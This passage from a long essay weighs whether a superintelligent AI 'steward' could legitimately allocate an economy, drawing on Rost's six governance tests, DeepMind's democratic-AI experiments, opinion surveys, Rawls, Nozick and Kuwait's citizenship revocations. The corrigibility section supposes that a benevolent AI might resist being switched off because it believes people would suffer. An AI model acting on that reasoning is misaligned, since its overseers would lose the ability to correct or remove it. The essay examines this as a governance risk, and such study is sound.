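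Rost describes three ways legislatures hold central banks to account. The banks publish minutes and explain their decisions at press conferences, their leaders testify before legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end. Legislators can also change the bank's instructions. New Zealand's parliament added an employment goal to its central bank's goal of stable prices in 2018, and a new majority removed the employment goal in 2023. The European Central Bank is harder to control, because all EU member states would have to agree to change the treaty that sets its mandate.

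Central banks also have a narrow job. Anyone can check the inflation rate against the target, while no single number would show whether a steward had divided an economy well. Interest rates help some people and hurt others, but a central bank does not decide whether Ruth gets a loan for her kiln. She can take her plans to several commercial banks.

A legislature can also replace a central bank governor who does badly, because other economists know how to do the job. A parliament that dismissed the steward would immediately need people or other machines able to supply food, medicine and electricity, and after thirty years of full automation there might be none. In that case, the legal power to remove the steward would be worth little.

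The checks on a central bank work partly because one can fail without the others failing. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint them. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious fault one time in five. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If all three depend on the overseers understanding the institution's actions, they may fail together, and the chance can be as high as 20 percent. Rost expects the checks to fail together when an AI is far more capable than its overseers.

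### Six tests for an AI authority

Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies how to govern advanced AI, makes the point that checks fail together as part of a wider argument. He thinks theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, he applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override the AI or end its role, and must renew that role periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. The arrangement he tests is therefore much more cautious than giving a steward final say over an economy.

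| Test | The question | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure; better design might help |
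| Accountability | Must it justify itself and face consequences? | Depends mostly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends mostly on technical progress |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because the AI's role would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work because it does the work well, and when it exceeded its mandate in a crisis, people would approve afterward. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. Independent judges who enforced a written mandate might slow this growth. Resilience fails because everyone depends on one system, though several AIs that check one another might reduce that risk.

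Corrigibility is a problem even for a benevolent AI. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could have a dictator appointed for up to six months. Cincinnatus, one such dictator, resigned after sixteen days, but he had equals around him who expected him to go. A benevolent AI might believe, perhaps correctly, that people would suffer if they switched it off, which would give it a reason to resist. Its good intentions toward the Hales would not guarantee that it would let them remove it, so its designers would have to ensure that separately.

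Rost's result on non-domination is only as strong as Pettit's theory. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer would look at how likely the AI is to interfere, and might not see a failure.

Rost's result on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. An AI's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools might fix. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access. Rost expects incomprehensibility, because an AI limited to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage over them. That seems too pessimistic for many decisions, because people can often check a result without understanding how it was reached. A locksmith may need years of skill to open a safe, but anyone can see that it is open. The steward might search through millions of ways to divide electricity and find one that leaves every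 household with more than it has now. The Hales could check that result on their own meter.

This would not help with choices that leave some households better off and others worse, or whose effects take decades to appear. For those, the Hales would have to trust reasoning they could not test, and Rost concedes that no existing theory explains how ruling them that way could be legitimate. He suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. Wisconsin courts apply a similar limit to software that predicts whether convicted people will reoffend. Judges may consult it, but it may not determine the sentence. This arrangement depends on judges being able to reach their own decisions, and the Hales would likewise need a way to refuse the steward's proposals, whether by vote or household by household.

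## An AI-designed sharing rule put to a vote

In 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published an experiment in which an AI designed a rule for dividing money. People played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted between them, and most chose the AI's. The stakes were very small, at most £8 per player, and the AI was primitive by today's standards. The experiment is still useful for asking what winning a vote gives an allocator the right to do.

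### The investment game

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people play online in groups of four. One player, chosen at random, received 10 coins in every round. The other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group. The players put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among them.

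The AI's rule was compared with three other rules. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three players have 4 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times what each player put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
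| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, each coin put in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who gave it gets back only 0.4. Players could do better by keeping their coins and sharing in what the others gave, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removed that temptation but left the initial inequality in place. The liberal egalitarian rule encouraged the poorer players to give more. The richer player, who in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, gave less when the others were poorer.

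Training the AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used about 4,000 earlier participants' games to train neural networks that imitated people. These simulated players also voted. In pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on how much they got back relative to the coins they started with. A simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

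1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))),

where a and b are the player's total payouts under the two rules, divided by the coins the player received each round. A player who got one round's coins more under A would vote for it about 80 percent of the time. The AI tried out ways of dividing the fund and adjusted them to win as many simulated votes as it could.

### How the AI's rule did

The researchers then recruited 2,508 new people, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another rule before voting between the two. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to 50 percent to show which rule people preferred.

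Like its closest rival, the winning rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they put in, but it returned almost nothing to anyone, rich or poor, who put in less than about half.

The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees in the AI's place and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62.4 percent preferred the AI's rule to these human referees, who tended to give poorer players too little for generous contributions. The players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some might have preferred a human if they had known.

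### A better-paying manager that people liked less

The AI in that experiment tried to win votes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues later trained an AI to maximize the total amount players took home (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). A manager handed out resources from a shared pool of up to 200 units, and each of four players decided how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent. If the pool ran out, the game ended for everybody.

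Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5 percent of those games reached the fortieth round with all four players still receiving anything. When the manager gave in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60 percent of games lasted, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were shut out for good. The AI also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the AI, 65 percent of games lasted, and a little over half of those still had all four players. Players took home about 150 percent more than under the best simple rule.

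The researchers studied what the AI did and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The rule mixes equal shares with proportional ones, and the weight on equal shares is

w = (R / 200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. A full pool is split equally. At 194 units the two methods count about the same, and at 180 equal shares count for only about a tenth.

A retrained version of the AI earned players more in total than this simple rule, but players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. An allocator that aimed at their earnings had therefore missed something they cared about, though it is hard to tell what. The simple rule produced more equal results, but the researchers had also explained it to players, whereas they deliberately told the AI's players only the AI's goal. Players may have preferred the simple rule as much for the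 explanation as for the rule itself.

### Would people let AI replace their representatives?

Surveys about something much closer to a steward get very different answers depending on the question. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians," on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 1.40 among 990 people in Britain, where nearly four in five gave the lowest answer, and 2.21 among 2,117 people in Japan. Support was higher for AI that helped members of parliament decide, but still averaged only 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found people in both countries fairly open to AI for routine administration and less so for decisions that need discretion.

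Young Americans seem much keener. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a fall 2025 poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. The Heartland Institute, which favors free markets, sponsored it. According to The Washington Times (2025), the question began "If AI continues to improve" and asked about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy. Of those polled, 41 percent supported the proposal and 49 percent opposed it. Besides being young, the respondents were asked about a better AI than the one they knew.

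The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs recurring international surveys about AI, put several questions to 1,103 people in 69 countries. It recruited them online, and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. Of these people, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which reports an earlier round, found 38 percent. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. And 65.8 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people.

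Many respondents apparently accepted the distinction behind David Estlund's objection to expert rule, between knowing better and having the right to rule. They weren't especially attached to human rulers either, since only 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them.

Distrust of AI's abilities explains some of this reluctance, but probably not all. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people in Britain short descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare benefits and bail. When the description stressed that AI made the service more efficient, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it stressed that nobody could understand, challenge or reverse the use of AI, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The Hales could feel a similar loss of control even if their steward never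 made a mistake.

Few people have faced the choice in a real election. An "AI mayor" ran in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, but its support fell in later elections, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). The same paper cites a survey in which more than 60 percent would accept giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest, which would leave AI far short of the final say.

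### What the players agreed to

DeepMind's players agreed to much less than a steward would need people to agree to. They had tried both rules and were choosing one for four more rounds. The researchers had already decided, without asking them, how many coins each player would get (10 for one, 4 for the others), how fast the fund would grow, and which rules would compete. A steward would make the equivalent decisions for an entire economy, including what Ruth starts with and which proposals she gets to vote on.

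They also voted for a fixed rule, not for an AI that would keep making decisions. The rule took no account of earlier rounds, and the researchers could draw it as a simple chart, so a clerk could have applied it without the AI. Voters who approve a published formula know what they will get next year, while voters who approve a steward with discretion accept decisions it hasn't made yet, some of which will bind people who were too young to vote, like the Hales' daughter. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government," and they want elected people to put policies into effect.

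Minorities in the game had a protection that they would lose under full automation. For comparison, the researchers trained another AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, it paid mostly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The richer player stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and 57.2 percent of voters preferred the original AI's rule. The richer player was safe from the majority because the majority needed that player's coins. In an economy run by machines, nobody needs anything the Hales produce. A steward that aimed only at winning votes could give 51 percent of people nearly everything, and the other 49 percent would have nothing to withhold.

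### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes a majority vote cannot show what a group wants. Suppose Ruth and two neighbors, Ben and Amina, have to choose one use for a plot of land.

| | Ruth | Ben | Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Pottery | Playground | Wood |
| Middle | Playground | Wood | Pottery |
| Worst | Wood | Pottery | Playground |

Ruth and Amina prefer the pottery to the playground. Ruth and Ben prefer the playground to the wood. Ben and Amina prefer the wood to the pottery. Whatever they choose, two of the three would rather have something else.

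Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. If the neighbors first choose between the playground and the wood, the playground wins but then loses to the pottery. If they first choose between the pottery and the playground, the pottery wins but then loses to the wood. A steward could choose either order and truthfully say that a majority had backed the result.

When people divide a fixed amount by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, majorities can always keep replacing one division with another. If three people split 100 coins equally, two of them can vote to take 50 each. The third can then offer one of those two 60 and keep 40, which both prefer. A majority could likewise vote to replace equal credits for every household, so equal credits would need some protection from majority votes.

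Voting does not always cycle from one winning rule to another. When DeepMind's researchers had simulated players vote on a wide range of hand-designed rules, none could beat the liberal egalitarian one. It may have helped that these rules paid players according to what they had and what they gave, so a majority could not single out particular players to lose.

The result of a vote can depend heavily on the procedure, so someone might prefer a machine that reads everyone's wishes directly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers this idea and objects that citizens would lose their equal share of control and their means of contesting decisions. Even if the machine knew the three neighbors' rankings perfectly, it would still find no majority winner. It could ask how strongly each neighbor feels, but it would then have to decide how to compare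 Ruth's feelings with Amina's.

### Why reasonable people keep disagreeing

John Rawls thought much disagreement would remain even if nobody was selfish or badly informed, as Ruth, Ben or Amina might be. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he gives several reasons, which he calls the burdens of judgment. Evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting. People who agree on what matters can still weigh it differently, partly because they have led different lives. Many concepts are vague in borderline cases. And no society has room for every value, so even a good choice means giving something up.

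A steward could lighten some of these burdens because it could sort through evidence far better than people can. Others would remain. Ruth's father spent his life as an engineer, and more facts about pottery won't give him Ruth's experience. Rawls thought free institutions naturally produce this reasonable pluralism. He concluded that a society could unite around one full account of the good life only if the state used its power to suppress the others. He feared this even where the official doctrine was reasonable, so a steward's good intentions would not remove the danger.

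Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, whatever their religion or philosophy. He also wanted society to judge people's shares by all-purpose goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful in almost any life. Ruth and her father could both accept equal credits on this basis, because neither has to agree with the other about pottery. But at least one of them could not accept a steward that gave out clay according to its own view of a life well spent, even if most people had voted for it.

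Equal credits still favor some ways of life over others, because someone who wants to herd cattle needs far more land than someone who wants to read. Rawls accepted that some ways of life would decline under any fair arrangement.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

If people will never agree on the best way to live, they could live in different ways in different places. Robert Nozick develops this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He lists dozens of very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks utopia would have to be a framework in which people can start communities, join those that accept them, and leave.

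He begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it can do the same and move out. You could not keep a world where the others served you, because they would leave for one where they didn't. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine a better world that others would also stay in. Because people are free to leave, anyone who creates a world has a reason to treat its members well.

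Nozick admits that real communities fall short of this. Their number is limited, moving is costly, neighboring communities get in each other's way, and a community may hide the alternatives from its members or refuse to let them leave. He therefore wants a central authority to settle disputes between communities and enforce the right to leave. Within those limits, a community may be as strict as its members like. It could ban private property or make everyone pray at dawn, rules that Nozick would not let a state impose on a whole country.

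This would make votes on sharing rules much less troubling. The 45.5 percent who voted against the AI's rule in its closest contest could form a group under the liberal egalitarian rule. With enough land, Ruth, Ben and Amina could live near a pottery, a playground and a wood. They would still have to decide together about anything all communities share, such as a river, and majority votes on that could also cycle without producing a winner.

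### Could a steward host the framework?

A defender of the steward can say that it would run Nozick's framework better than his own minimal state, which protects people's property and contracts but does not tax some people to support others. In that state, someone who owns nothing has a right to found a community but lacks the means. A steward could give every community land, machines and a yearly share of output, let it run them as it liked, and pay moving costs for anyone who wanted to leave. Far more people would then have a real choice of how to live.

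The offer is good, and on this point it improves on Nozick. But the steward would still decide the size of the shares, and no way of setting them treats all communities alike. Suppose each person brings a community 100 credits a year and needs 80 for food and housing, and a clinic costs 10,000. In a town of 5,000 people, each person pays 2 credits for the clinic. In a village of 200 potters, each would have to pay 50 but has only 20 to spare. No community with fewer than 500 members could afford a clinic, even if it spent all its spare credits on one. The steward could give small communities more, but it would then have to decide which of them deserve the extra.

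The AI would also settle disputes between communities. Smoke from the potters' kilns may drift into a village that moved to the woods for clean air. Either the potters have to stop or the villagers have to put up with the smoke, and whoever decides is choosing between two ways of life. Nozick's central authority would face the same dispute, but the losing side could complain with less to fear because that authority, unlike the AI, would not own both villages' land or supply their food.

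The right to leave depends on who holds the share. If it belongs to the community, Ruth loses it when she goes, so a majority that has voted against her pottery can make it almost impossible for her to leave. If it belongs to her, she can take it with her, and the community has a reason to treat her decently, much as the right to withdraw may have kept members of China's early collectives working. Her departure could still hurt the people she leaves, who may have built a school counting on her credits. Somebody must decide how much notice she owes them and what happens to children whose parents want to stay. She also can't leave the steward, which supplies every community she could move to.

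Splitting up these jobs would help. A court could hear the dispute about smoke, a separate office could protect people who want to leave, and voters could set the shares by a published formula, perhaps one that an AI had designed and they had already tried. None of these bodies needs to own the land, and communities could own theirs outright. The AI could still do useful work, such as planning power lines and advising the potters on their clinic, but it would no longer be an economic steward.

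## Oil-funded abundance in the Gulf states

The potters' village lacks a clinic only because its 200 people have too few credits to spare. If machines could build a clinic in every village and filter the smoke from every kiln, a steward would have far fewer conflicts to settle. One could argue that such abundance makes allocation too trivial to threaten freedom. The oil-rich Gulf states offer a partial test, because their governments have long given citizens a great deal while needing little of their work or money. Kuwait is the hardest case for the argument, because since 2024 its government has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of whom lost incomes or services that depended on it.

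### Why plenty might make allocation harmless

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a world where nature gave everyone whatever they could want, with no work and no uncertainty. He argued that nobody there would have thought of property or justice, because there is no point in dividing up goods when everyone has more than enough. Someone whose coat was taken could pick up another just as good. People already breathe as much air as they like, and no authority decides who gets how much.

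A steward could not make everything as plentiful as air, but the argument has force even if it only comes close. Hayek's planner had to rank people's needs because more milk for children left less for farm workers' wages. With enough of everything, the steward could meet both needs and would have no reason to ask Ruth why she wanted a kiln. Its mistakes would also do little harm. If it gave Ruth the wrong apartment, she could exchange it that afternoon, whereas a poor family that receives the wrong food may go hungry.

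Hume's condition that there be no uncertainty matters a great deal, though. Nobody can cut off Ruth's air, but almost everything else would reach her through the steward, which could stop sending it even if its supplies were unlimited.

### What Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens

Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax. The state gives them free schooling and health care, sells them electricity and fuel far below cost, and helps families buy or build a home. It also employs most working citizens. In 2011, to mark fifty years of independence, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (then about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food. Qatar, which has fewer citizens and enormous gas reserves, does not charge its citizens for household electricity or water.

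In both countries, most residents are foreigners, who receive much less than citizens. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

Kuwaitis used to have more say over their government than other Gulf citizens. From 1963 they elected a 50-member assembly that could question ministers and vote them out, although the emir chose the prime minister and women could not vote until 2005. Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved the assembly in May 2024 and suspended several articles of the constitution. In May 2026 he also ended elections to the Municipal Council, where voters had chosen 10 of the 16 members, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens denied right to elect Representatives to Municipal Council* (2026). Qataris elected 30 of the 45 members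 of an advisory council for the first time in 2021. In 2024 they approved constitutional changes in a referendum, and the emir now appoints every member.

### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* gives the fullest account of the campaign, which began in March 2024, when the government withdrew citizenship from 11 people, including the founder of an Islamist party. The campaign grew rapidly from that October. By April 15, 2026, a group that tracks decrees in the official gazette had counted 71,059 people named in them, or 4.6 percent of citizens. Many of their wives, children and grandchildren held citizenship through them and lost it too. Estimates that include these relatives range from 250,000 to 300,000 people, or 16 to 19 percent of citizens, but rest partly on anonymous sources. In August 2025,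 the interior minister put the number at close to 50,000. The government stopped announcing figures regularly the next month, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026).

The decrees have continued. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) says the people affected in October reportedly included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports that the government withdrew citizenship from another 33 people in December.

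New Lines Magazine finds that most of the people affected had obtained citizenship legally, although the government says it is correcting fraud and illegal dual nationality. Many were women who had married Kuwaitis and given up another nationality to become citizens. An estimated 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship in about two months from December 2024, or more than 500 a day. Others had received citizenship for exceptional service to the country, among them a famous singer and an actor. When asked about them, the interior minister gave no legal reason and wondered what an artist had contributed, since artists get paid for their work.

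Kuwait's constitution allows the government to withdraw citizenship only within the limits of the law. But with no parliament sitting, the emir could rewrite that law by decree. Under Decree-Law 52 of April 2026, a woman who became Kuwaiti through marriage and has no children loses her citizenship if her husband dies or the marriage ends. Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026) reports that the decree also makes every decision about nationality an act of sovereignty, which courts may not review. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Three reform decrees*, people could previously appeal as far as the Court of Cassation, Kuwait's highest ordinary court.

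People who lost their citizenship could lose almost everything else the state provided. *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026) lists banking, schooling, health care, jobs and pensions, which all require a valid identity document. New Lines Magazine's reporters met a mother who lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives. One of her children has special needs, and she expected she could not pay the rent without the allowance. *Salary suspension for women with revoked Kuwaiti nationality* (Arab Times) describes how some employers stopped paying women until the women changed their legal status.

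The government later gave much of this back. In September 2025 it began treating women naturalized through marriage, and people naturalized for exceptional service, like citizens for many purposes (Arab Times, *Women and Noble Deed Holders Regain Kuwaiti Privileges*, 2025). In June 2026 the Cabinet approved 22 rights and benefits for people who had lost their citizenship, covering work, housing, education, health care, property, aid and pensions (Al-Sharhan, *Cabinet Approves 22 Benefits and Rights for Those Whose Citizenship Was Withdrawn*, Al-Jarida, 2026).

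These benefits now depend on how people behave. The government suspends them if a court convicts the recipient of a state security crime or of harming the emir, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait issues guidelines for its citizens stripped of nationality*. It also suspends them if the recipient does not obtain another nationality or a valid residence document within a year. The interior minister said on television that women would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". A mother can therefore receive the same allowance as before but have much more reason to keep quiet.

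Getting citizenship itself back is harder. A grievance committee that the government set up in March 2025 received more than 14,000 appeals in the first ten days after its website opened, according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy. But the committee is not a court. It examines grievances and makes recommendations, and its deliberations are confidential, according to Kuwait Times. In 2017 an earlier emir restored citizenship to opposition figures who had lost it in 2014. Naharnet's *Kuwait to Restore Citizenship of Opposition Figures* quotes one member of parliament thanking him for his "generous gesture". In other cases, the government withdrew people's citizenship in 2018, restored it in 2023 and then withdrew it again. These people are much like Philip Pettit's slave with a kind master.

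Some withdrawals of citizenship look like punishment for dissent, much as the Czechoslovak and Venezuelan governments used jobs to silence critics. On July 28, 2026, two exiled activists took petitions to the Kuwaiti embassy in London. That evening the emir withdrew their citizenship, along with that of three other activists and a cleric, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). Most of the people who lost citizenship were not activists, and even people who have kept theirs live under the threat of losing it. When reporters asked a young Kuwaiti whose family had broken no rules whether he could lose his citizenship overnight, he calmly answered yes.

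A shortage of money may explain part of Kuwait's campaign to withdraw citizenships, as a defender of the abundance argument could argue, but saving money is unlikely to have been its only aim. bne IntelliNews suggests that years of deficits gave the government a reason to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits, and the war on Iran in 2026 then disrupted its oil exports. But the government had withdrawn most of these citizenships before the war, and it later restored costly benefits to many of the same people. New Lines Magazine traces the campaign to a long dispute over who counts as a real Kuwaiti, which more oil money would not have settled.

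### What exclusion costs as people get richer

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If c is what Ruth receives and 1 is bare subsistence, her welfare is then

ln(c),

the natural logarithm of c. Suppose the steward either sends her one unit too little or cuts her off so that she has only subsistence.

| | Income of 100 | Income of 10,000 |
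|---|---|---|
| Loss from a one-unit error | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Loss from being cut off | 4.6 | 9.2 |

When her income rises from 100 to 10,000, the small error matters about a hundred times less, as the abundance argument implies. But the loss from exclusion doubles, because ln(10,000) is twice ln(100).

The steward's errors might also grow as it delivers more. Ruth loses about 0.01 from a 1 percent error at either income, so abundance makes errors trivial only if they grow more slowly than output.

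Ruth would end up with 1 in either case, so having been rich first would not leave her worse off. But the threat of losing everything would deter her more. A study of Venezuela's petitions modeled a person who signs only if her opposition to the ruler outweighs the punishment she expects. If the punishment is exclusion and its probability stays the same, Ruth's opposition would need to be twice as strong before she spoke up.

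The doubling depends on measuring welfare as the logarithm of income. If welfare leveled off at high incomes, for example as 1 − 1/c, the loss from exclusion would hardly grow, from 0.99 to 0.9999. But it would not shrink under any measure that counts more income as better. Greater abundance can therefore make small errors harmless without reducing the harm of exclusion.

Abundance could still be well worth the risk. By the logarithmic measure, Ruth should prefer an income of 10,000 to a guaranteed 100 unless her chance of exclusion is above 50 percent. She would be even better off with 10,000 and a minimum that nobody could take away.

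### Does oil income keep autocrats in power?

Exclusion would be less of a threat if people could remove an allocator that abused its power. Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth makes that harder.

The American political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less tax to withhold if they don't get one. It can also buy support and pay for more police. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income and earlier level of democracy. This was also true outside the Middle East.

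Such a comparison could mislead if oil countries differed in other ways. Ruling families governed Kuwait and Qatar long before anyone exported oil from them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data that went back to 1800 for some of them. In simplified form, they asked whether

democracy = country effect + year effect + b × oil income + error,

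where the country effect captures everything lasting about a country, such as its old monarchy. A negative b would mean that countries became less democratic when their oil income rose. They found no such pattern, and in some versions democracy rose with oil income.

This method has its own weakness. If a monarchy discovers oil and stays a monarchy, its democracy score does not change, so oil seems to have had no effect, even though the monarchy might have fallen without the money. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing oil countries with neighbors that had little oil, but those neighbors may differ in other ways.

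Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized control of the oil. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after that change, so analyzing two centuries of data together could hide the effect.

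Their reply is persuasive because Ross's explanation depends on governments receiving the money. But it does not prove that oil caused autocracy, since much else changed in the 1970s, including the price of oil. Their result also concerns dictatorships that might become democratic, so it is consistent with Norway, which has remained a democracy since it found large oil fields in 1969.

A government funded by machines would depend even less than Kuwait's on its citizens' taxes and work. A benevolent AI would not use that independence to stay in power, but the people who control its instructions might. Norway's example suggests that people should have a working way to remove their rulers before abundance arrives.

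Elections are also a weak check on a ruler who can decide who votes, as Kuwait's history shows. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of the ruling family who wanted to become emir registered many Bedouins as citizens by origin, which gave them the right to vote and run for office. Bedouins' share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975, according to New Lines Magazine. The present emir has instead taken rights away, barring naturalized citizens from voting or running for office in August 2026, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office*.

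### What stays scarce amid plenty

Even a steward that never cut anyone off would have to allocate some things machines cannot make more of. The economist Fred Hirsch called many of these "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Their supply is limited, or they are worth less to each person as more people get them. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

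Location is the clearest example of something that stays scarce as people get richer. Suppose a lake has room for ten houses and a hundred families want one. If all their incomes rise a hundredfold, they can bid a hundred times as much, but ninety families still have to live elsewhere. Kuwaiti families have often waited more than ten years for state housing, largely because the government controls most of the land and releases it slowly. Oil money could pay for the houses much more easily than it could shorten the wait for land.

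Status is similarly scarce, since only one potter can be the most admired in the country. Kuwait's government let women who had lost their citizenship keep public jobs, pay and promotions but reserved supervisory posts for citizens, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait approves full employment entitlements for female government workers stripped of citizenship*. These women could earn as much as their colleagues and still rank below them.

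Attention is also limited, because potters together cannot receive more hours of it than other people have to give. If Ruth's neighbors find new pots mainly through the steward's recommendations, the steward largely decides whose work they notice. Political office stays scarce too, since an assembly of 50 has 50 seats however rich the country is.

Energy and matter would become scarce for very large projects. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If power use grew by 3 percent a year, it would equal all that sunlight in about 300 years. Ruth's kiln would make no difference, but a plan to build cities in orbit could compete with millions of other people's plans. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also doubt that automation would end scarcity.

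Disputes over lake houses are much less dangerous than disputes over food, and abundance could ease some of them. Abundance could also support many more villages, clubs and competitions in which people might earn respect. People could settle many of these disputes without the steward's judgment, for example by assigning lake houses by lottery and electing their own officials. But if the steward gave houses and recognition to people whose lives it thought worthwhile, it could press people hard to live in ways it approved of, even while keeping everyone well fed.

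### A minimum that the provider cannot withdraw

Abundance makes people more secure if it gives them a minimum that the provider cannot withdraw. If Ruth has an income of c and is sure of m whatever the steward does, she loses ln(c/m) if she is excluded. With an income of 10,000, she loses 9.2 if the minimum is 1, 4.6 if it is 100, and about 0.7 if it is 5,000. But if her income rose and the minimum stayed the same, she would again have more to lose.

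Abundance makes such a minimum much easier to provide. Guaranteeing everyone 100 would take the entire output of a society that produces 100 per person, but only 1 percent of the output of one that produces 10,000. Kuwait's government had the money to provide a generous minimum for citizens, but it made most of their benefits depend on citizenship, which the emir can now withdraw without court review. The Cabinet can also take away the 22 benefits of 2026, which it granted. Under a law described in Arab Times' *Kuwait grants retirement to women affected by citizenship revocation*, the Cabinet may let people who have lost their citizenship keep some benefits if it thinks this serves the public interest.

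A minimum would be secure only if people were entitled to it whatever their legal status or opinions, and if someone other than the provider enforced it. It would also help if people held some of what they needed themselves. If the Hales owned solar panels, a well and machines that could grow their food, the steward could not cut them off by canceling a delivery. It could still send someone to take the machines, so the Hales would also need the independent courts and officers that any legal entitlement depends on. With those protections, Ruth could tell the steward that it had given the lake house to the wrong family and risk only the part of her allotment above the minimum.

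## Unconditional cash and what it frees people to do

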